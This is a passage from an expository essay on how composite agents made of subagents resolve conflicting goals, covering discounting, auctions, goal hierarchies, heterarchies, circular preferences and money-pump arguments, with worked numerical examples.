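### Signals from one day to the next

A person's present conduct can act as a signal to the same person later. The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2009), in *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, uses this to explain willpower. He starts from evidence that people and other animals discount delayed rewards hyperbolically. In a simple version, a reward worth A if it came at once has a present value of

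A / (1 + kD),

where D is the delay and k measures impatience.

Suppose that the discount rate k is 1 per day, that a cigarette is worth 6 to an ex-smoker, and that the benefit of refusing it is worth 10 but comes a day later. Ten days beforehand, the cigarette is worth 6/11, or 0.55, and refusing is worth 10/12, or 0.83, so she plans to refuse. When the cigarette is in front of her, it is worth 6 and refusing is worth 10/2, or 5, so she smokes. Her preference reverses although she has learned nothing new about either option. Ainslie infers that a mind contains a population of competing processes, each with a reason to predict and forestall the others.

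Now suppose that she will face the same choice on five consecutive days. From today's point of view, smoking every day is worth

6(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 13.7,

while refusing every day is worth

10(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) = 14.5.

If she takes today's choice as evidence of what she will do on the other days, she refuses the cigarette. She is following what Ainslie calls a personal rule, which no one else enforces. If she lapsed, she would lose both the benefit of refusing one cigarette and her expectation of keeping the rule. Ainslie gives the similar example of a dieter who eats a piece of chocolate. The dieter may no longer expect to keep to her diet, even though she will not notice any gain in weight.

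The rule is vulnerable because smoking today and refusing on the other four days would be worth 15.5, more than refusing every day. To keep the rule, the ex-smoker must therefore doubt that she would stop after one exception. If refusing today would assure her of refusing all week, she will keep the rule only if she thinks that smoking today brings at least a 56 per cent chance of smoking every day. She may deceive herself by deciding that a cigarette at a wedding doesn't count. If she then makes the same excuse at other parties, she will have less reason to trust the rule.

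Experiments support part of this account. Kirby and Guastello asked students to choose between a smaller reward at once and a larger one a week later. Students who made a separate choice each week for five weeks took the smaller reward much more often than students who made all five choices at the start. Rats choosing between amounts of sugar water showed the same pattern, so the effect does not seem to depend on human culture. These results show that choosing a whole series makes the larger rewards more attractive, but they do not show that people turn separate choices into a series by treating each as a prediction.

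Kirby and Guastello came closer to testing this when they suggested to students that each weekly choice predicted the later ones. The students became moderately more patient. Ainslie accepts that self-prediction is hard to study in a controlled experiment, and relies partly on thought experiments instead. In *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie (2001) also grants that people experience themselves as basically unitary, and that if bundling choices really is central to forming intentions, it has been recognized surprisingly little.

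### Why report truthfully?

A subagent may do better by misreporting its values. In the earlier example, summing the subagents' reported values kept the animal in its burrow. If Subagent 1 had doubled its reported value for the open ground to 20, that option would have beaten the burrow's total of 19, and Subagent 1 would have got 10 instead of 4. This is a danger if subagents can learn which reports serve their own goals, but not if a fixed formula determines each report, as in Humphrys's W-learning.

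Making subagents pay for control can discourage them from misreporting how much they value it. In a second-price (Vickrey) auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose that control is worth 10 to Subagent 1, 8 to Subagent 2 and 7 to Subagent 3, and that losers get and pay nothing. If all three bid truthfully, Subagent 1 wins, pays 8 and gains 2. If Subagent 3 bids 12 instead, it wins but pays 10 for something worth 7, and loses 3. Subagent 1 can't gain by bidding less than 10 either, because it would still pay 8 if it won and would give up its gain of 2 if it lost.

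More generally, suppose a subagent values control at v and the highest rival bid is m. Winning gives it v − m, so it wants to win only if v is greater than m. Bidding v makes it win only in that case, whatever the others bid. The auction is therefore incentive-compatible, meaning each participant does best by reporting its values truthfully. If winners paid their own bids, Subagent 1 would want to guess the second-highest bid and offer slightly more.

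This argument assumes that a losing subagent does not care who wins, but Subagents 2 and 3 both want the animal to stay in the burrow, so each would benefit if the other won and paid. Staying is worth 15 to them together, but neither alone has a reason to bid more than Subagent 1's 10. The auction therefore sends the animal into the open, as winner-take-all did. This shows that a truthful auction does not always choose the action with the highest total value.

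### A society of bidders

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, trained a composite agent made of bidders that each maximise their own profit. Each bidder can perform one action or skill, and at every step they hold a second-price auction for the right to act. The winner pays the second-highest bid, performs its action and collects any reward. It then receives the highest bid in the next auction, as payment for the situation it has produced. Its profit is

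r + γb′ − p,

where r is the reward, b′ is the highest bid at the next step, γ is the discount factor and p is the price it paid. A bidder can thus profit from opening a door even if the reward lies in the next room, because another bidder will pay for the chance to collect it.

All the money comes from the rewards for the composite agent's task. The bidders compete, but unlike the animal's subagents, they don't want different outcomes for their own sake. The design gets selfish parts to serve one given goal. John Holland proposed a similar scheme in 1985, in which winners paid their own bids to the previous winners, but Chang and colleagues knew of no proof that such schemes optimised the composite agent's goal.

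If every bidder offers the total reward that its action can lead to, the highest bidder always takes the best action. Truthful bidding is each bidder's best strategy in a single auction with fixed values, but in a chain of auctions the value of winning depends on later bids. Chang and colleagues prove only that truthful bidding in such a chain is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no bidder can gain if only it changes its strategy.

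Worse equilibria can exist too. Suppose control is worth 1 to one bidder and 2 to another, but they bid 100 and 0 respectively. The first bidder wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to displace it, so neither has a reason to change, and the less valuable action continues. Overbidding can also create a market bubble. A bidder that values control at 10 could bid 50 against a rival's 8 and still pay only 8. The previous winner would receive 50 and learn to overvalue whatever led to this situation.

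Chang and colleagues' remedy is to include at least two copies of every bidder. Copies place the same value on winning, so if they bid truthfully, the two highest bids are equal and the buyer pays what the previous winner receives. The copies also compete with each other, which discourages careless bids.

In the simplest test, four actions gave rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The society with copies learned bids closest to these values and made the best choices. A harder test used a line of six positions, with a reward of 0.8 only at the right-hand end. Learned bids varied randomly, so even copies did not always bid the same amount. When the seller received the highest bid but the buyer paid the second-highest, bubbles remained, and the bidder for moving left outbid the one for moving right. When the seller received only what the buyer paid, the society with copies learned fastest of any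 design. Without copies, the same payment rule drove bids close to zero and the society failed to find the best route.

The method also worked with more complicated actions. One society learned to restore a displaced image of a digit, so that an existing program could recognise it, by choosing two movements from six rotations and shifts. Its average reward was 0.933 out of a maximum of 1. Another society chose among ready-made skills for opening a door and reaching a green or blue goal. It learned with less experience than a single learner using the same skills, and adapted faster when the reward moved from the green goal to the blue one.

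Chang and colleagues suggest that the society adapted faster than the single learner because each bidder learned from its own transactions. Consistent with this, more of the single learner's weights changed after the switch, and by larger amounts. The paper describes this analysis as suggestive. It also proves that a truthful equilibrium exists, but this does not guarantee that learning bidders will reach it.

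## How does a ranked hierarchy of goals control behaviour?

A goal hierarchy ranks goals in advance, whereas an auction decides at every step which subagent's goal prevails. The ranking holds either because the higher goal overrides the lower one when they conflict, or because the lower goal is set as a means of achieving the higher one.

### Strict priority and thresholds

Suppose an animal ranks safety above food and can forage in one of two places. The first has 100 units of food and gives the animal a 0.90 chance of surviving the day. The second has no food but gives it a 0.91 chance. Under a strict ranking, the animal considers food only when both places are equally safe, so it goes to the second place however much food the first holds.

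In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues study learning agents with this kind of ranking. The agent finds the ways of acting that maximise its first reward, then chooses from among them those that maximise its second, and so on. The researchers prove that their algorithms converge on this behaviour, and use the algorithms to place safety constraints on an agent.

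An agent with strictly ranked goals can compare any two options, but no expected-utility maximiser can have such a ranking. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to a 0.91 chance of survival without food, 0.4 to a 0.90 chance with 100 units of food, and 0 to a 0.90 chance without food. A gamble then offers a one in ten chance of the best option and otherwise gives the worst. The gamble's expected utility is 0.1, so a maximiser prefers the 100 units. But the gamble gives an overall survival chance of 0.901, so an animal that strictly ranks survival above food prefers the gamble. Changing the 0.4 to any other number above 0 does not help, because a small enough chance of the best option produces the same disagreement. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which no single reward can represent an agent's preferences, and replaces the single utility with a list of utilities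 that the agent compares in order.

A threshold makes the ranking less extreme. If the animal treats any survival chance of at least 0.85 as safe enough, the two places tie on safety, so it takes the 100 units. But the cutoff is abrupt, so the animal still chooses a place with a survival chance of 0.85 and no food over one with a chance of 0.849 and plenty of food.

Thresholds also make learning harder. Suppose an animal's first goal is to eat 10 units of food in a day and its second is to rest. It reaches a fork where one path offers 6 units and no rest, and the other 3 units and a place to rest. It should take the second path if it has already eaten 8 units, but the first if it has eaten only 5. The best action depends on the animal's past as well as its location, so a learner that records only locations cannot always choose correctly. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic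 Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the Bellman equation, on which Q-learning rests, does not apply to such tasks. They describe earlier methods as heuristics without guarantees, some of which fail to reach the goal. A strict ranking can avoid this difficulty. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* shows that an agent with strictly ranked goals has one fixed way of acting that is best from every starting point, provided its preferences do not depend on the past.

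It is also easy to write a rule that is meant to rank goals but doesn't. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a system that learns to generate scientific ideas, which are scored on a checklist of five primary and four secondary items. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward counts only the primary ones. Otherwise the reward counts all nine, to encourage progress early in training. An idea that meets every primary item earns 5, while one that meets three primary items and all four secondary items earns 7. If the second idea improved to meet a fourth primary item, its reward would fall to 4.

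### Layers that override one another

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) built priority into a robot's wiring. His subsumption architecture has layers that run at the same time. The bottom layer keeps the robot from touching anything, the next makes it wander, and a third picks out distant places and steers the robot towards them. Each layer works without the layers above it. A higher layer can block a message inside a lower layer for a set time, or replace the message with its own.

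For example, one module in the bottom layer treats every object the sonar detects as a force pushing the robot away. If the total force is large, the module sends the wheels a command to retreat. The wandering layer combines the same force with its own heading and replaces the retreat command with the resulting direction. Another module in the bottom layer still halts the robot if something is directly ahead.

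Layers therefore do not override one another in order of importance. Avoiding collisions matters most, but every other layer can interrupt the layer that handles it. The robot stays safe because the higher layers take obstacles into account and because the halting module keeps running beneath them. In Brooks's example, a robot inspecting a railway hears a train. Getting off the track becomes more important than checking the next few ties, but the robot must still keep its balance as it leaves.

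With only the bottom layer running, Brooks's robot settled in an open space until something approached, and two people could herd it through doorways. With the second layer added, it set off in a random direction after a few seconds. With the third added, it headed for the farthest point in the room and went around people who walked in front of it. Sonar errors sometimes placed its destination behind a wall. The pull of the destination then balanced the push of the wall and the robot stopped, much as the summing agent did in *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents*. A module in the robot's third layer detected that it was idle and started a search for a new destination. The robot was tested for only a few hours, in a laboratory and a machine room, and Brooks says the moving obstacles deliberately moved slowly.

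The original architecture deliberately stored nothing, so a later robot, Herbert, had no record of what it had decided to do. Bryson, in *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, recounts that when Herbert reached for a drinks can, its arm hid the can from its camera. Its searching behaviour would then take over, so it could never pick the can up. A timer solved this by switching off competing behaviours for a while.

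### Targets that come from above

In perceptual control theory, which William T. Powers set out in a 1973 book, a higher goal sets a lower one instead of overriding it. The theory treats behaviour as the work of feedback loops, each of which compares a perception with a target and acts to reduce the difference. In *Levels of HPCT*, Nickols (2016) writes that each level of loops supplies the target for the level below and receives perceptions from it.

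*A model of kinesthetically and visually controlled arm movement* (Powers, 1999) simulates an arm that points at a moving object. The top level compares the positions of the fingertip and the object as the eyes see them, and uses the difference to set targets for the arm's height, sideways direction and reach. The middle level compares these targets with the joint angles it senses, and sets targets for the spinal reflexes at the bottom level, which control the length and tension of the muscles.

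The reflexes alone cannot hold the arm up. They resist with a torque of about 3 newton-metres for each radian (57 degrees) that the arm is out of place. If gravity exerts a torque of 2.4 newton-metres, the arm drops until the two balance, at

2.4 / 3 = 0.8 radians,

or about 46 degrees. In Powers's simulation, an arm with reflexes alone sagged by as much as 45 degrees.

The middle level corrects this by raising the reflexes' target for as long as the arm hangs too low. In the example, it stops when the target is 46 degrees too high, because gravity then brings the arm to exactly the right position. The middle level therefore reaches its goal even though the reflexes never reach theirs. With the middle level active, switching gravity on made no visible difference to the arm's position, but the arm's characteristic response time rose from 0.10 to 0.15 seconds.

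No level has to calculate in advance which forces will produce the movement, because a loop with a target keeps correcting its output until it meets the target, whatever the disturbance. Powers contrasts this with theories in which the brain issues a general command and lower centres fill in the details. He compares such a command to a decision to buy 100 shares, which does not allow for the stock market being closed or the broker being ill.

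The simulation shows that a hierarchy of simple loops can control an arm, but it doesn't show that human arms work this way. Powers warns against drawing conclusions about real behaviour from it, and he relies partly on what he calls "rather aged memories" for the anatomy of the middle level. The top level was also unfinished. It tracked slow movements accurately, but when the object jumped suddenly, the fingertip could start out 45 degrees or more off course.

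### Managers and workers

Powers designed his loops by hand, whereas Dayan and Hinton (1993), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, let each level learn which commands to give the level below. Their agent had to find a goal in a maze of 32 by 32 squares. They divided the maze into quarters, then divided each quarter the same way, and so on, with a manager for each area. A manager can order the level below to move north, south, east or west into a neighbouring area, or to search the current one, but only the lowest level moves the agent.

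Each manager rewards its subordinate for carrying out the order, whether or not the order was wise. If a manager orders a move east when the goal lies to the west, the subordinate earns its reward for getting the agent east and earns nothing for going west, even if it happens upon the goal. The lower levels can therefore learn to get around the maze before the agent has found the goal. Like the bidders in Chang and colleagues' auctions, subordinates maximise only their own reward, but their managers decide what earns it.

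Dayan and Hinton also limit the information each level receives. A manager does not find out how its subordinate carried out an order, and the subordinate does not find out what the order was for. This keeps each learning problem small. A manager that directs movement among four quarters has far fewer situations to learn about than one that must choose a step from each of 1,024 squares.

The hierarchical agent was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first, because it wasted moves on impossible orders and on searching the wrong areas, but it then learned to reach the goal much faster. The same happened after the researchers moved the goal, since the lower levels had already learned to navigate the maze. In larger mazes, the advantage appeared after fewer trials. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune either learner, so they advise caution about the size of the difference.

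The division into areas also caused mistakes. At one square, the trained agent went north because of where the boundaries fell, although south was better. Each subordinate must also learn to carry out every order its manager might give, including useless ones. The method therefore suits environments where the task changes, because skills that are useless now may become useful later.

### Why do hierarchies arise?

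In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) gives a general reason to expect hierarchies in nature. He imagines two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. If the telephone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses only the group he is working on when he is interrupted.

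Suppose that an interruption comes with probability p each time a watchmaker adds a part. The average number of attempts to add a part before he completes a group of n is

((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p.

Tempus has to complete one group of 1,000, while Hora has to complete 111 groups of ten.

| Chance of interruption per part | Attempts per watch, Tempus | Attempts per watch, Hora | Tempus's work relative to Hora's |
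|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 2.3 million | 1,174 | about 2,000 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 times |

Simon's estimate for the first row is about 4,000. He counts each of Hora's attempts at a group as five parts of work, the average lost to an interruption, but Hora finishes nine groups in ten, and each of those takes ten parts. Correcting this doesn't change his conclusion. The lower rows matter more, because they show that Hora's advantage depends on frequent interruptions. If interruptions are rare enough, Tempus is slightly faster, since he has no groups to join together.

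The argument also assumes that finished groups are perfectly stable, that unfinished ones collapse completely, and that the risk of interruption does not grow with group size. Simon concedes these assumptions are not very realistic, but thinks they understate the advantage of building in stages, since large unfinished assemblies are probably more fragile than small ones. He concludes that hierarchies are common because they are the complex forms that have had time to evolve.

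Simon extends the argument to problem solving with the example of a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. The click has the same effect as a stable group, because the solver can finish one dial and leave it alone. A subgoal helps in the same way, provided the agent can tell when it has met the subgoal and later steps do not undo it.

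Simon explains why complex things have parts within parts. He uses "hierarchy" for any such nesting, and explicitly includes systems in which no part commands another. An animal could therefore have evolved from stable parts without any of its goals outranking the others.

Bryson reports two arguments that bear more directly on whether some processes set tasks for others. Karl Lashley argued in 1951 that nerves are too slow for each finger movement of a pianist to trigger the next, so a separate process must activate the whole sequence. Richard Dawkins added that it is more efficient to learn and store a useful skill once than separately for every situation that calls for it. Both arguments make such control plausible. But as Gardner and Heyes pointed out in 1998, being able to describe behaviour as goals and subgoals is not evidence that a hierarchy produced it.

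Simon also identifies a condition that helps a manager work with limited information. He imagines an insulated building in which thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Within hours, the cubicles in a room reach nearly the same temperature, while differences between rooms last for days. After that, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building's temperature will change. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. A manager can likewise ignore detail if events inside each area settle quickly and affect other areas only through a few summary facts. When these conditions don't hold, Dayan and Hinton warn, a manager that sees only the summary may face a problem it cannot solve.

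### Neglected goals and slow responses

Under strict priority, a low-ranked goal may never influence behaviour. If the animal can distinguish a survival chance of 0.9001 from one of 0.9000, its options will hardly ever tie on safety, so it will stay in the safest place it can find and starve. Humphrys's strictly ranked program also did poorly in his simulated house, though he compared it with learners that he had tuned to that house.

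Tyrrell's simulated animal world provides a closer comparison. The animal has to eat, keep warm, avoid two kinds of predator, sleep at home and mate as often as it can, over as many as ten days and thousands of decisions. Tyrrell found that a hierarchy in which every behaviour stays active and contributes to the final choice did better than stricter hierarchies. Bryson then tested a controller that ranks its main goals strictly but considers a goal only once its activation passes a threshold. She reports that it significantly outperformed Tyrrell's best design in the same world. The animal can then rank fleeing first and still eat, because fleeing is not considered when no predator is near. The result favours ranking with thresholds over pure ranking, although it comes from one simulated world and from the designer of the winning system.

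Maes, another designer of artificial agents, objected that a hierarchy creates a bottleneck that makes an agent too slow for a changing environment. She proposed a network in which goals, perceptions and actions activate one another without any central order. Every hierarchical design beat this network in Tyrrell's tests, partly because it did not focus on a sequence of actions for long enough and tended to dither.

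Maes's objection does apply to an agent that sends every perception to one central reasoner. *Hierarchical Control*, part of a textbook on artificial intelligence, calls this a bad architecture because slow reasoning about distant goals cannot react to obstacles in time. It recommends giving the lower layers shorter time horizons and running them faster. For example, Brooks's robot can halt without waiting for its route planner, and Powers's simulation updates the spinal reflexes four times for every update of the levels above.

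Fast lower layers handle events that their designer expected, but they may not detect when the whole agent should change its plans. In Bryson's example, a hungry dog walking to the kitchen passes a dropped sandwich. Its walking reflexes won't make it stop, and a planner that waits until the dog arrives will miss the sandwich. She concludes that an agent in a changing environment also needs a process that watches for important events in parallel and can interrupt the current plan.

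### Subgoals that outlive their purpose

A subgoal can also persist after it has stopped being useful, and Dayan and Hinton's rules make this likely. A subordinate has no information about the purpose of its order, is rewarded for obeying whether or not that purpose is served, and keeps control until the agent enters a new area at the manager's level. If the order is impossible, such as to find the goal in an area that does not contain it, the subordinate could search for ever, so Dayan and Hinton's system needs a time-out.

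The delivery robot in *Hierarchical Control* also has a timer. Its top layer holds a list of places to visit and passes them one at a time to a middle layer, which steers towards each place and around obstacles. If the robot has not arrived after 200 steps, the middle layer gives up. The top layer then moves on to the next place, whether or not the robot reached the last one. This limit keeps the robot from trying forever, but the robot does not check whether the visit still matters. If someone cancels a delivery after ten steps, the robot may spend another 190 trying to make it. Herbert's timer instead kept the robot from dropping a subgoal too soon. A fixed time can be too short or too long because it does not depend on whether the higher goal still needs the lower one.

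A more flexible solution is to let the higher process withdraw the subgoal. Suppose a person wants caffeine and sets about getting coffee, but the machine is broken and there is tea in the cupboard. The part of them pursuing coffee should now stop. A subagent that cared only about coffee might instead keep pushing them towards a café or interfere with making tea.

A managed subagent works within limits set by another process, which can redirect it, alter it or shut it down. An unmanaged subagent pursues its goal by any means it can find and resists interference. A subagent can also be partly managed, like a feudal subordinate whose manager chooses its task and reward but cannot call it back before the task is finished. The degree of management accounts for much of the usual distinction between instrumental goals, which an agent pursues for the sake of something else, and terminal goals, which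 it pursues for themselves. Getting coffee looks like an instrumental goal as long as the process seeking caffeine can call off the search for coffee.

Close management can make subagents less useful, because a limit that rules out a few harmful actions may also rule out many useful ones, and a subagent that cannot consider certain options may miss the best way to do its job. The alternative is to rely on subagents whose own goals lead them to cooperate, for example by reporting honestly and accepting correction. They need less supervision, but this approach depends on choosing them well. The case for it rests on informal observation, and none of the robot and simulation experiments above compares the two approaches.

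To manage another subagent, a subagent must also rank above it. Minsky's See and Move each set tasks for the other, so neither can decide when both should stop.

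## What is a heterarchy of goals, and are circular preferences irrational?

See and Move form a heterarchy because neither ranks above the other. McCulloch introduced the word for a stranger case, in which the first of three goals overrides the second, the second overrides the third, and the third overrides the first. An agent with such goals can have circular preferences, which many philosophers and economists regard as irrational.

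### McCulloch's ring

McCulloch starts from the reflex, which originally meant a disturbance that begins in an organ, travels through the nerves and returns to the same organ in a closed loop. He holds that all purposive activity runs in such loops and that each loop determines a goal. To choose, an animal needs two acts that it cannot perform together and a connection through which the loop for one act inhibits the loop for the other.

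Suppose loop A inhibits loop B, and B inhibits loop C. We can draw them on a flat sheet as three nested rings, with A on the outside and a short line connecting each ring to the next one inside it. No lines cross, however many rings we add. McCulloch concludes that any hierarchy of values needs only a network that can be drawn on a plane without crossings.

Now suppose C also inhibits A. The connection from the innermost loop to the outermost has to cross B. McCulloch points out that it would cross nothing if we drew the network on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The three inhibitory connections then form a circle that runs across all three loops but is not part of any of them. By his count, six neurons are enough for the whole network.

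McCulloch uses this network to argue against a single scale of value. If all values were amounts of one thing, such as pleasure, we could give each goal a number, and the goal with the higher number would always win. In the ring, A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. He infers that values have no common scale, and that no theory based on one could predict the behavior of an animal with these six neurons. The animal would also have no highest good, since every goal loses to some other goal. McCulloch therefore sees circular preference as a higher order of consistency.

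McCulloch's argument about numbers is sound, but his argument about topology is weaker. The connection from C to A crosses B only because he draws the loops one inside another. If we place three separate loops at the corners of a triangle, each can inhibit the next without any lines crossing, so a circular network can fit on a plane. McCulloch also says that experiments in aesthetics, economics and conditioned reflexes had already found circular preferences, but his only reference is to his own earlier paper with Walter Pitts. His ring shows how a nervous system could produce circular preferences, but not that any nervous system does. It also leaves open what happens when all three goals are active at once. A would suppress B, which would release C, which would suppress A, so the outcome might depend on which loop became active first.

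### Three kinds of heterarchy

Later writers use the word more broadly. *Neural perspectives on morality due to beguiling mechanisms* defines a heterarchy as an organisation whose elements are unranked, or can control one another in different ways as the situation requires. It adds that a heterarchy can contain hierarchies or form part of one. This definition covers arrangements with quite different consequences for an agent's preferences.

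| Arrangement | Example | Does it imply circular preferences? |
|---|---|---|
| Circular priority | A overrides B, B overrides C, and C overrides A | Yes, if priority decides each choice |
| Priority that depends on circumstances | Feeding overrides resting in a hungry animal, but not in a tired one | No |
| Mutual service | See works for Move while Move works for See | No |

An agent whose priorities depend on circumstances can have an orderly ranking at every moment. Suppose that when an animal is hungry, it ranks food first, then warmth, then safety. When it is cold, it ranks warmth first, then safety, then food. When a predator is near, it ranks safety first, then food, then warmth. An observer could see it choose food over warmth while hungry, warmth over safety while cold, and safety over food while a predator is near. Together, these choices look like McCulloch's ring, but each comes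 from a different ranking. A utility function that depends on the animal's condition as well as the options can represent all of them.

Two processes can serve each other without having conflicting goals. *Heterarchies*, a section of Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, explains why See and Move do not fit into a simple hierarchy, where each process takes instructions from one supervisor and gets help from its own subordinates. See may have to check the arm's path for Move while it is still waiting for Move to shift a block, so it needs a temporary memory to return to its own job afterwards. This memory allows each request to finish even though neither process is in charge. See and Move are not working towards different outcomes, so their arrangement gives no reason to expect circular preferences.

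### Cycles from orderly subagents

A composite agent can have circular preferences even if none of its subagents do. Suppose the agent chooses between any two of three options by majority vote, and its three subagents rank the options as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | A | B | C |
| Subagent 2 | B | C | A |
| Subagent 3 | C | A | B |

Subagents 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B. Subagents 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C. Subagents 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A. Every vote is two to one, with a different pair in the majority each time. Voting theorists have known this result, the Condorcet paradox, since the eighteenth century.

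If the subagents choose among all three options by voting on two at a time, the order of the votes decides the outcome. If they vote on A and B first, A wins but then loses to C. If they start with B and C, they end up with A, and if they start with A and C, they end up with B. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the winner, even if every subagent votes honestly.

Requiring a larger majority does not prevent cycles. In *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, Bar-Hillel and Margalit consider a rule that prefers one option to another if it is better in at least eleven respects out of twelve. Twelve options are enough to produce a cycle under this rule. Suppose twelve subagents rank the options in the same circular order, but each starts at a different place. Each option then beats the next by eleven votes to one, and the last beats the first by the same margin. Requiring unanimity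 would prevent cycles, but it would leave many pairs of options unranked, so the agent would have incomplete preferences instead.

The cycle depends on the selection rule as well as the subagents. If each subagent gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its third, A, B and C each total 3, and an agent that sums the values is indifferent between them. Summing cannot produce a cycle among fixed options because it gives each option a single number.

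Even a ranking of goals can lead to a cycle if the agent ignores small differences. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe an employer who cares more about intelligence than experience, but treats candidates as equally intelligent if their IQ scores differ by less than three points. Suppose the first candidate has an IQ of 115 and seven years' experience, the second 117 and three years, and the third 119 and none. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because each pair counts as equally intelligent and the first of the pair has more experience. But the third has an IQ four points higher than the first, so the employer prefers the third to the first. The psychologist Amos Tversky found people who seemed to use such a rule and predicted their circular choices. A fixed cutoff, such as treating any survival chance of at least 0.85 as safe enough, does not have this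 effect, because it sorts each option the same way whatever the alternative is.

### May's marriage experiment

The mathematician Kenneth May looked for majority cycles within individual people. In an informal experiment, he asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, whom they saw only in pairs. The students were not allowed to say they were indifferent.

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
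|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

A is better than B in intelligence and wealth, B is better than C in intelligence and looks, and C is better than A in looks and wealth. A student who preferred whichever candidate was better on more attributes would therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Seventeen students had these circular preferences, and none had the opposite cycle. The other 45 ranked the candidates consistently, 21 of them from most to least intelligent.

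The number of cycles is weak evidence by itself, because about a quarter of the students (15 or 16) would have produced a cycle if they had all tossed a coin for each pair. The direction of the cycles is better evidence, because coin tosses would have produced about as many in each direction. May took the direction as a sign that the 17 students were using the majority rule.

The students could also have produced such cycles by changing their priorities between questions. Suppose that a student picks one attribute at random each time and chooses the candidate who is better on it. In each pair, the student has a two in three chance of choosing A over B, B over C, or C over A. The probability of May's cycle is therefore 8/27, compared with 1/27 for its reverse. If all 62 students had chosen this way, about 18 would have produced the first cycle and about two the second, which is close to the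 observed 17 and none. Random choice of attributes does not explain why so many students ranked the candidates by intelligence, though some may have cared about intelligence throughout. Because each student chose only once per pair, May could not tell whether their priorities were circular or had shifted during the experiment.

May (1954) concluded in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that utility theory cannot reflect people's preferences even approximately in many economic situations. His data seem to support a narrower conclusion, since nearly three-quarters of the students chose consistently. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that people can weigh one attribute against another, and are more inclined to do so once they realise their choices are circular.

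A later experiment, *Transitive Mate Preferences*, asked people to choose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners, for both short and long relationships. Overall, each of the four models that rule out circular preferences explained the choices better than the four that allow them. This is a stronger test than May's because repeated choices help to separate lasting preferences from momentary ones.

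Cycles can be more common when an experimenter designs the options to produce them. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe three gambles whose payoffs depend on which of three equally likely events occurs.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| Gamble B | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| Gamble C | $200 | $300 | $100 |

Each gamble offers the same chances of the same amounts, so an expected-utility maximiser who cares only about money is indifferent between them. But A pays more than B in two events out of three, B pays more than C in two, and C pays more than A in two. A person who mainly wants to avoid picking the gamble that turns out worse would therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) tested lotteries inspired by a similar paradox. They found that cycles can be the most common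 pattern of preference, even after considering whether people with consistent preferences might have produced them by choosing partly at random.

### The money pump

The standard argument against circular preferences is that someone could exploit them. *Money-Pump Arguments* illustrates it with an academic who has three possible contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank is worth a slightly lower salary, but prefers C to A because it pays much more. The academic holds contract A, and the dean proposes three trades:

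1. The academic pays $20 to exchange A for C.
2. The academic pays $20 to exchange C for B.
3. The academic pays $20 to exchange B for A.

The academic now has the original contract and is $60 poorer, although each trade seemed to be an improvement. The dean can then repeat the cycle. According to this argument, anyone whose preferences allow this must be irrational.

In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty describes a common reply that the academic may foresee the exploitation and refuse to trade. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) work through what foresight would achieve. They assume that only the last trade costs money, and write A⁻ for A minus a small payment. The academic still prefers A⁻ to B, and C to A⁻.

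An academic who knows about all three trades can reason backwards. At the last trade, the academic would exchange B for A⁻. Accepting the second trade would therefore mean exchanging C for A⁻, so the academic would refuse it. The first trade then leads to C, which the academic prefers to A, so the academic makes that one free trade, stops and loses nothing.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz then reverse the order of the offers, so that the same foresight leads to a loss. The academic starts with A, and the offers end as soon as the academic accepts one.

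| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Academic's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ | Offer 2, which leads to B | Accept, because A⁻ is better than B |
| 2 | B | Offer 3, which leads to C | Accept, because B is better than C |
| 3 | C | A | Accept, because C is better than A |

The academic accepts the first offer and pays to keep a contract they already had. An academic who ignored the future would have refused, because A is better than A⁻. Foresight therefore protects someone with circular preferences from some money pumps but exposes them to others.

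The three subagents who vote by majority fall into the same trap. Subagents 2 and 3 would vote for C at the last offer, so Subagents 1 and 2 would vote for B to avoid ending up with C, and Subagents 1 and 3 therefore vote to pay for A⁻. All three would rather keep A without paying, and they could if Subagent 3 committed to voting for A instead of C at the last offer. Refusing every offer would then leave them with A, so Subagent 3 would gain by giving up its chance of C, because it would get A instead of A⁻.

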